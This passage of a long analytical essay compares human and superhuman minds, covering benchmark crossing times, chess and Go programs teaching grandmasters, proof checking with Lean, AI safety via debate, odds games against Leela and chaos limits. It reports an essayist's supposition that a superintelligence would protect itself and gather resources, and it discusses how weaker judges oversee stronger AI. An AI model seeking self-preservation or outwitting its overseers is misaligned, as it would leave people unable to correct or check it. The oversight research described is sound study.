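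So he retracted his claim about time but kept his claim about the room above human intelligence. The two are logically independent, as he implies, but the claim about time was important to his warnings. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had expected AI to make a sudden local leap in capability within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. A former colleague recalled understanding him to mean that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Five years is short compared with the history of AI, but long enough for governments and companies to notice and respond.

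Yudkowsky and some others think the crossing was slow because language models learn by predicting human writing. Ordinary human writing is plentiful, so a model gets to a roughly human level very quickly. Going further in the same way would need a huge supply of writing by people far cleverer than average, which doesn't exist. If they are right, a machine that learned in another way might still cross the human range quickly.

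Critics answered that if models had quickly reached the human level and then run out of suitable text, the length of the tasks they can complete should have grown more slowly afterwards, but it kept growing at least as fast. Defenders replied that this evidence compares successive models, while their claim was about the training of a single model. One training run takes a model from random output to roughly human performance in months, but every later advance has needed new research by people.

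Human text also can't explain why progress was slow in the older cases. The chess programs of 1957 to 2006 didn't learn by imitating human writing, and they still took half a century to cross the human range. The explanation may be right about language models, though.

Some people in the discussion denied that language models had reached the level of the village idiot. They argued that models know so much that they can do well on tests without being very intelligent, and that they need far more examples than a person to learn anything new. Others asked whether an AI working alone for weeks could replace even the least capable members of a profession. One participant thought that in 2025 it couldn't in many professions, even where it was better at most of the separate tasks, so by that standard AI hadn't started to cross the human range in those professions.

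### Fast crossings since 2025

Since that exchange, some scores have risen much faster than chess ratings ever did. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. QbitAI, a technology news outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best model in July 2025 solved about 5% of the 50 problems then in Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

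The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the set between the two tests. But the corrections can't account for much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the early score on the rest would have been only about 9%.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. That harness used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37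 points, more than the difference between Opus 5's score in July and Astra's 62.7%. The Foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models.

These rises show how fast models improved, but we can use them to measure a crossing of the human range only if we know how people score on the same tests. The Foundation reports that people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game. That sets the top of the human range but not the bottom, and Astra's comparable score hasn't reached the top. FrontierMath Tier 4 has no standard human score. Its problems come from several specialised fields, and few mathematicians could solve many outside their own.

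GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, has scores for both ends of the human range. Experts get about 70% right in their own field, according to Romero and colleagues, while capable people from other fields do no better than guessing. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report for the finding that models went from 33% to 70% within 15 months. Models thus moved very quickly from the level of an educated outsider to that of an expert. As in chess, though, the bottom of the human range is also the bottom of the test's scale, since nobody who tries can be expected to do worse than guessing.

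Fast crossings were also common before 2025. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within 18 months of its introduction. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that at least one family of models had reached 80% on nearly every pre-2025 benchmark it surveyed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where AI passes an expert baseline, it does so quickly and doesn't fall back, but warns that a benchmark score is not the same as a capability.

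One reason for the speed is how people choose benchmarks. A test is useful to developers if current models fail it but the next few might pass, so test writers look for tasks slightly beyond what current models can do. Measurement therefore starts shortly before models cross the human range. Nobody chose chess for this reason, because people had been playing it for centuries before there were computers.

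The time also depends on how steeply a benchmark's scores rise with a model's capability. By Epoch AI's formula, models that gain 15 points a year on its index will need just under two years to go from 5% to 95% on ARC-AGI, the older test with coloured grids, and almost five years on the equally difficult WeirdML.

### What the calendar measures

How long machines take to cross the human range depends on how wide the range is and how fast people improve the machines. A project that needs 1,000 years of one researcher's work takes a century with ten researchers and a year with a thousand, if they can divide the work. Few people worked on computer Go in 1987, while companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. A shorter crossing today may therefore be due to a narrower range or just to more effort.

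The method matters at least as much. A reader of Alexander's essay suggested that early chess programs improved steadily because they searched all possible moves. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 30 times as much computing, or nearly five doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, each extra move takes almost ten years. Real programs skip unpromising moves, so they progressed faster. If this explanation is right, the 49 years reflect the price of computing and the inefficiency of the search, and are weak evidence of the distance between a beginner's mind and a champion's.

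AlphaZero used a different method and went from random moves to superhuman chess within 24 hours. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* does not count this as a fast crossing, because other programs had reached the level of weak human players decades earlier. That is reasonable for measuring how long the world had to get used to chess computers. But AlphaZero's day is as good a measure as the 49 years of how far apart a beginner and a champion are, and the two measurements differ by a factor of almost 18,000.

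AlphaZero learned in a day, far faster than any person, but it needed far more games to do so. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), the program played about 44 million games against itself to surpass the best chess program of the time. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero used about 240 such lifetimes of practice.

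Crossing times are therefore good evidence of how much warning people get, though poor evidence of how large a step is. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* explains that a slow crossing would leave more time between AI useful enough to change the economy and AI capable enough to be dangerous. People could use that time to study the weaker machines and correct mistakes.

Warning time can shrink even if the distance stays the same. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports, the testing organisation METR found that the length of tasks AI systems complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, AI systems would go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 160 hours, in a little over four years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months, which would cut this to about two and a half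 years.

AI Impacts adds that past crossing times are a worse guide if future progress happens in a very different way, for instance because AI systems improve themselves. All the crossings in its series depended on human researchers, who had to devise and test each improvement at human speed.

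## What a weaker mind can predict, learn and check

Once a machine has passed the best people at something, people have to deal with it as the weaker side. According to the staircase, they would then be in the position of Urban's chimpanzee in front of the skyscraper. But people who call a stronger mind "incomprehensible" may be denying us any of four abilities:

- foreseeing the outcome: knowing how things will end once the stronger mind has acted;
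- foreseeing the next act: knowing what it will do now;
- understanding the act once explained: seeing why it was a good thing to do;
- checking the result: telling whether what it produced is correct.

The chimpanzee at the building site has none of these four abilities, but a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster lacks only one. She knows she will lose, though she can't guess his next move. Afterwards he can explain why he moved his knight, and she can probably follow him. When the game ends, she can see for herself that it is checkmate.

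### Knowing the end without the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what he believes when he believes that Garry Kasparov plays chess better than some other grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. Asked to predict either player's move, he would make the same guess, the best move he could find himself. His belief is about how the game will end. He expects Kasparov to win, and the better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a win. The Elo formula likewise predicts results without using the moves.

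Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue makes could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they couldn't foresee its moves, although they knew it would try to win. The name for this state of mind, *Vingean uncertainty*, comes from Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI safety. As a program gets better than us, we become less sure of what it will do next but more sure of the outcome.

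The name comes from Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else".

The argument applies only to someone who predicts every move. Someone who predicts a master's moves correctly nine times out of ten will get all forty moves right in only about one game in 68, and a single mistake can lose a game. So a weaker player can foresee many of a stronger player's moves and still lose nearly every time.

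A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that we could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get its exact moves. That is true, but it would take far too long to be useful during a game. A second computer running a copy of the program would be fast enough. People can therefore sometimes predict a machine's next act by first putting a copy of it in the same situation. This works well for a chess position, which anyone can set up again exactly, but less well for a business negotiation.

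A thought experiment on Arbital shows how forecasting the outcome of a game differs from forecasting its moves. Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down the probability you assign to each legal move. If you have no idea what it will play, you might give each of 20 moves a 5% chance. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On every turn, your forecast is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and easily beat RandomBlue.

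You would also react differently to a move you thought very unlikely. If Deep Blue makes it, you have probably missed something and your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas if RandomBlue makes it, it is probably just a bad move picked at random.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that he will arrive if he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. A commenter on the essay replies that this isn't strange, because a thermostat is predictable in the same way. We can predict that a room will be at 20 degrees tonight without knowing when the heating will come on. The commenter is right that great intelligence isn't needed, because the outcome is easier to predict than the steps for anything that keeps correcting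 its course towards a target.

### Whether there is "no way to know"

The chess examples show that we can sometimes predict the outcome of a smarter mind's actions without predicting the actions themselves. If we know what a mind wants and that it can get it, a bigger lead makes the outcome easier to foresee. Kasparov is more certain to beat a beginner than to beat a strong master. Urban writes in Wait But Why that there is "no way to know" what a superintelligence will do or what the consequences will be for us. He is mostly right about what it will do, but his claim about the consequences is too broad.

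This depends on knowing the goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. If we don't know the goal, greater ability makes the outcome harder to foresee. A stranger who leaves without telling us where he is going will probably still be nearby this evening if he is a poor driver in an old car, but he could be almost anywhere if he is a pilot with his own plane. Most people who worry about superintelligence think we wouldn't know its goals well enough, so on their view Urban's conclusion about consequences may be correct even though his reason is wrong.

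Even if we know a machine's goal, we can predict only the things it covers. Yudkowsky knows he will reach the airport, but not whether he will pass a post office on the way. Suppose we describe the world after a machine has acted by answering 20 yes-or-no questions. The answers can combine in about a million ways. If the machine's goal settles one question, about half a million combinations remain, and what happens to us may depend on the other 19 questions. To foresee the consequences people care about, we would need to know what the goal implies for those questions too.

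The range of actions open to the machine also matters. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but does know that it won't reach out and knock the board over. A machine that can send messages, spend money and write software has far more options, so it is much harder to be sure what it can't do. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, we already know perfect play, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child.

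Finally, we may know something about a smarter mind's methods even if we know nothing about its goals. Arbital imagines that we find a giant alien machine. We might guess that its metal pipes are hard so that they keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity is for. Urban himself reasons this way when he expects a superintelligence to protect itself and gather resources. "No way to know" is therefore too strong even when the goal is unknown, although knowing that a machine will seek electricity does not help us much in predicting whether it will leave any for us.

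### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Urban also thinks that a machine two steps above us couldn't explain itself to us. Chess is a good place to test whether a much stronger player can teach a weaker one anything, because AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, may have ideas that no human has had.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas inside the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

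AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues took positions in which the program had considered several lines of play and compared the line it preferred with a worse one. They looked for patterns in the numbers that were consistently stronger along the preferred line, and treated each one as a possible concept.

Most of these patterns were of no use, because they fitted only a single position or matched something players already knew. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on fewer than one in five positions that illustrated the concept. They trained the weaker version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. To find out which of the rest were new to people, they checked whether each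 concept was easier to build out of patterns in AlphaZero's games than out of patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

Each grandmaster got four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided. Then they saw the moves AlphaZero would have played in those puzzles, with no explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

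| | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One of the puzzles illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, inviting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn away from its place in front of the opponent's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen for two lesser pieces and get the better game. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

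A reader who barely plays chess can follow that explanation, even though a world-class player missed the idea. So an act can be very hard to foresee but fairly easy to understand afterwards. However, Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not capture the whole concept, and they find it hard to say what the puzzles for a given concept have in common. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to recognise something nobody can yet describe.

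The experiment is also very small. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones, and the grandmasters may simply have started looking for strange moves after seeing AlphaZero's answers. A control group of equally strong players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule out these explanations, but few players are at world champion level. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that the very best players can probably learn some of a superhuman program's knowledge, but it doesn't show how much, or what an average player could learn.

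### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger sample. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to score 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. If KataGo's own choice would win 55% of the time and the professional's move 52%, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100.

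The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose quickly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs came out in 2017. Players also began to depart from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the records. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Novel moves then improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, which nearly closed the gap.

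A point is one percentage point of winning chance, so these are small changes for a single move. But Shin and colleagues studied the first sixty moves of each game, of which a player makes about thirty, and thirty small gains can matter a great deal.

Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the players' moves had still improved when they left out every move that matched KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, and by that point 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. Moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's line, where a memorised sequence would be useless, also improved. The players must therefore have learned something more general about which moves are good.

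This timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave the question open. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps answer it. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. It also reports that young players gained considerably more than older ones, and that in one study the improvement levelled off in less than two years.

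So the professionals learned a lot, but they didn't catch up with the programs. About 40% of professional moves matched KataGo's choice, so a professional who guessed that KataGo would play the move he would play himself could expect to be right quite often. At that rate, though, he would correctly predict ten moves in a row only about once in 9,500 attempts, if the guesses were independent.

These studies show that a mind far better than us at something can still teach us about it, contrary to what some people infer from the staircase. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because people who learn from a chess program share its board, rules and goal, and so already know what its moves are meant to achieve. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) notes that games are still a rare example of machines changing how people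 solve problems. No experiment with chess players can settle whether some explanations are closed to us in principle.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone asks which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8,633. An obvious method is to divide it by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until one goes in exactly. This takes 24 divisions, because the first that does is 89, the 24th prime. But if a friend claims that the answer is 89 and 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication.

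The difference in difficulty between finding factors and checking them grows very quickly with the size of the number. If the two factors are well-chosen primes of 300 digits each, no published method would let today's ordinary computers find them within a lifetime. Multiplying them with the method children learn at school takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications, or 25 hours at one a second, plus the time for the additions. A patient child could check the answer without knowing how anyone found it or trusting whoever did.

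Many problems are like this, including crosswords, timetables and lost keys. But some claims are much harder to check than the factors of a number. Take the claim that White can force a win at chess. If the win takes three moves and Black has 30 possible replies each time, the checker has to consider 900 lines of play, because White must have an answer to every reply. If it takes ten moves, there are about 20 trillion lines.

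This is why neither study could score its players by checking their moves independently. Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, and Shin and colleagues used KataGo to rate moves. They had good reason to trust these programs. Anyone can check who won a game, and a record of wins over thousands of games is strong evidence that a program's moves are good in general, even if nobody can verify a particular move.

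### Seven hundred manuscripts in one day

Mathematicians have an unusually good way to check work, and in October 2026 OpenAI gave them a lot to check by publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. They include claimed solutions to famous problems, such as one about operator algebras that mathematicians have worked on since the 1940s.

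Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A normal proof leaves out steps that the author expects a trained reader to fill in, but a Lean proof must include enough detail for a computer to check every step. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026), which discusses an earlier OpenAI release, explains that a small core program called the kernel does the checking, and that it makes no difference who wrote the proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions, unless the kernel has a bug. So someone who couldn't have found the proof, or even followed it, can still be confident that it is valid.

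That confidence extends only to the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the one people have in mind. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that *a* − *b* is at least 0 for any natural numbers *a* and *b*. The proof is correct, but a reader who didn't know the definition would mistake the theorem for a false claim about ordinary subtraction. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but these are usually much shorter than the proof, so Lean removes most of the work of checking.

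A valid proof may also be less original than it looks. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra combined ideas from two papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Recognizing the earlier ideas took a mathematician who knew the field, because Lean couldn't have detected them. Thom's description also suggests that he understood the argument without much trouble.

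According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. People have to check the rest by reading them. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had already said results without a Lean version might contain errors. OpenAI promised to publish corrections as new versions and to keep the old ones public.

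An earlier trial suggests that such errors can be hard to spot. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish without experts whether such proofs are correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, but that experts found a mistake in one that OpenAI had been confident about.

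When a much faster mind finds unformalised proofs and people check them, the checking can take longer than the finding, even though a single mathematician can read a proof far more easily than find it. Each result in the October release took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service at the time. If each family has one main result, about 216 of these results have no Lean version, and the model would have produced them in 27 days of such thinking. At two weeks each, an expert would need more than eight years to check them. Many experts can share the work, but few people are qualified to judge any one result.

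If models write the Lean versions too, computers can keep up with the checking, and people will only need to read the statements. Understanding the proofs would still take longer. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted regards publication as the start of a process, because people need time to understand the results and connect them with the rest of mathematics. Until then, mathematicians may be sure that a theorem is true without being able to explain why.

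### When there is no cheap test

Most of what people might want from a much smarter mind is harder to check than a proof. Suppose a government asks a machine whether to build a port, and the machine advises against it. The government has no test like multiplication or Lean for this advice. The port's effects would take decades to appear, and if the government follows the advice, nobody will ever see them.

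Judging the adviser by its record, as people judge chess programs by their games, takes many results. Suppose an adviser gets 60% of yes-or-no decisions right, while a coin would get half. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with no more than a 5% risk of mistaking a coin for a good adviser, one needs about 150 decisions with known results. A chess program can play that many games in an afternoon, but a government that makes one such decision a year would need 150 years.

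Some parts of a plan can be checked sooner than others. An economist can verify the sums and the quoted prices, and an engineer can test whether the harbour wall would stand. These checks don't cover the judgement that ties the parts together, which may be most of what a clever adviser contributes.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to help the checker. Two strong systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

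A long addition shows why this could work. Two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. Each debater states a total for the first half of the list and one for the second half. Since they disagree about the whole, they must disagree about at least one half. They split that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge looks up. The judge's only other work is a few simple additions, to check that each debater's two halves add up to the total that debater claimed. The method works only if the disagreement can be broken into pieces small enough for the judge to check.

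In the 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues tested debate between language models that had read a story. Judges who could not see the story had to choose between two answers to a question about it. Debaters could quote the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

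These judges were weaker mainly because they hadn't read the story, and a genuine quotation can supply what they lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) added tasks, such as mathematics, programming and logic, in which the judge saw everything but was worse at reasoning. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not reliably improve on letting the judge answer alone. Debate seems to be better at passing on facts than at making up for a lack of ability, which is what separates the steps of the staircase.

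*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to ordinary advice. People judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong opinions. Those who followed a debate between two AI systems judged about 10% more accurately than those who consulted a single system. Debate helped people with mainstream views most, but it also moved some sceptics towards the right answer.

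All three experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, because they needed those answers to score the judges. Researchers testing whether debate helps people judge thirty-year plans would have to wait thirty years for the answers, and even then nobody would know how the rejected plans would have turned out.

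## What happens when unequal minds compete, persuade and trade

According to the staircase's claim of dominance, a higher mind gets its way whenever it and a lower mind want different things. But the lower mind may start with more resources, and the staircase doesn't specify how many more it would need to win. Since 2024, chess players have been finding out how large an advantage they need in chess by playing superhuman programs that start without some of their pieces.

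### A knight, a rook or a queen

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a free program that learned chess much as AlphaZero did. Its developers let people play it online at odds, meaning Leela starts the game without a knight, a rook or even its queen. The table shows some of the results, with a draw counting as half a point for each side. The seconds in the fourth column are added to a player's clock with each move.

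| Human player and rating | Date | Leela's handicap | Human's time | Human–Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, about 2,670 | March 2024 | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 7–3 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | autumn 2024 | knight | 15 min + 10 s | 3–15 |
| Awonder Liang, about 2,670 | December 2024 | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, 2,473 | January 2025 | knight | 60 min + 30 s | 4.5–3.5 |
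| Fabiano Caruana, about 2,800 | January 2025 | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 0.5–8.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, about 2,800 | May 2025 | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 2–14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, about 2,800 | June 2025 | rook | 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
| 17 players, average 2,166 | November 2025 | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 |
| Jeffery Xiong, over 2,700 at blitz | March 2026 | queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 |

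In March, Navara started a knight ahead and easily beat the first version of Leela. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that in December Liang, whose rating was almost the same, had the same advantage but lost to a newer version. In between, the developers had trained a network especially for games in which Leela starts a piece down. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that the network learned from games against a program that imitates strong human players.

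Thinking time matters about as much as the missing piece. Benjamin is rated more than 300 points below Caruana, but he narrowly won his match against Leela with an hour for each game, while Leela used only about a second per move. The day after that match ended, Caruana played nine games with three minutes on his clock and got one draw. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these programs on his home computers, reports both results in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

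*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that Leela, playing at rook odds, scored 71% in slow games against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. The Elo formula predicts that score for a player rated 2,321. In rook-odds blitz games (about five minutes per player) against members of the world's top 50, Leela scored 75%, which corresponds to a rating of 2,909. Without its rook, the same program therefore plays like a world champion in blitz but only like a good amateur when its opponents can think for hours. The exact difference is uncertain because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings.

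An extra piece gives the weaker player a lead that shrinks as she makes more mistakes than her opponent. The Jerusalem report values a knight at about three pawns at the start of the game, a rook at about four and a queen at about eight. Suppose a player with an extra knight loses a tenth of a pawn per move through small mistakes, compared with Leela's play. Her three-pawn lead will be gone after 30 moves. If more time halves these losses, the lead will last 60 moves, and she may have won by then. Leela makes so few mistakes that extra time helps it much less. The developers conclude in *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* that anyone who can win at knight odds in a slow game has a "fair time control", at which the match would be even.

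In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), Kaufman estimates that tripling a player's thinking time adds about 200 rating points. Nakamura's 14–2 defeat corresponds to a gap of 338 points, so he would need a little over six times as long to play evenly with the engine. Kaufman thinks he might need less, because he gave up some games early.

Swapping pieces also helps the side that is ahead. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, explains that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, even though the difference is the same. Leela therefore avoids exchanges, even when that means a worse move. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who has studied these games, says that playing the best moves matters much less in odds games than keeping up the tension. In Jerusalem, no one won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and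 some players lost with 92%.

Humans did sometimes win when given very large handicaps. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that two other grandmasters and nine international masters failed at the same speed before Xiong succeeded. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move helped a lot.

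Avoiding a loss to a stronger player is easier than winning. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur who posted his games in Kaufman's discussion thread, played 14 blitz games against Leela at rook odds and drew five, as many as Nakamura had. In several of these draws he blocked the board with pawns and then moved his king back and forth between two squares, for over a hundred moves in one game, while Leela failed to find a way through. He won no games but did much better than his rating would suggest, because he had found a kind of position in which Leela's skill was of little use.

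These results show that a better thinker can still lose to an opponent with more resources. But the difference in resources may have to be large, and a handicap that was big enough can quickly become too small when someone improves the machine. The weaker side also has an easier time in chess than in most conflicts, because the rules guarantee the human an extra piece at the start of every game, and Leela can only take it by playing well. Outside chess, the weaker side would have to protect its advantages both before and during the contest.

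### Where more skill stops helping

AI Impacts divides tasks by how far human skill is from the best possible. In noughts and crosses, nearly anyone can learn to play perfectly. In chess, people are far from the best possible play. Some tasks, such as predicting the path of a pinball, are so hard that no mind can be good at them.

Perfect play in noughts and crosses always ends in a draw, so a superintelligence can win only if its opponent makes a mistake. It might be better than we are at causing mistakes. Against a careless opponent, for example, it should open in a corner, because only one of the eight possible replies, the centre, then preserves the draw. After an opening in the centre, four replies do.

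In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider the opposite case, tasks too hard for any mind. They draw on chaos theory, the study of systems where small uncertainties grow exponentially. Predicting such a system, like the weather, even a little further ahead requires far better measurements. In some systems the improvements eventually stop, because nobody can measure with unlimited precision.

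AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works this out for a simplified pinball table, where a ball rolls without friction between three round disks and the player wants to keep it bouncing among them for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between any two disks is at least 5 centimetres.

Suppose the player knows the ball's path only to within a small distance *d*. It could be on either of two parallel paths that far apart. Because the disk is curved, the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles, and the difference is at least *d*/*R* (in radians). A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles this difference. When the ball reaches the next disk, the two paths are therefore at least this far apart:

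2 × *L* × *d* / *R* = 2 × 5 × *d* / 2 = 5*d*.

Every bounce makes the uncertainty in the ball's position at least five times larger. If the player starts with an uncertainty the size of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, twelve bounces multiply it by 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents the player from starting with much less uncertainty, since fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain.

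A person who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre will lose track of it after about three bounces, while a machine that can place it a million times more precisely will lose track after about eleven. No amount of further intelligence will get the machine to twenty.

The same page explains why some people are still much better than others at real pinball. Experts catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and bring it back, mostly avoiding the part of the table where nobody can predict the ball. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader extends this to planning in general, arguing that a good planner would come up with plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that these limits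 would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

The pinball result also applies only to someone who can't touch the ball once it is moving. A player who could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it back on course would need to predict only one bounce ahead, just as a chess program can win without foreseeing the end of the game.

Heninger and Johnson think that parts of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for the same reason, though the evidence about whole brains is unsettled. If so, even a superintelligence might be unable to control a particular person precisely for long. But a machine doesn't need to foresee everything people will say to change their minds, because it can read each reply before it answers.

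### Debate champions against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of highly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. They then chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for the position, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading language models, and participants didn't know which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

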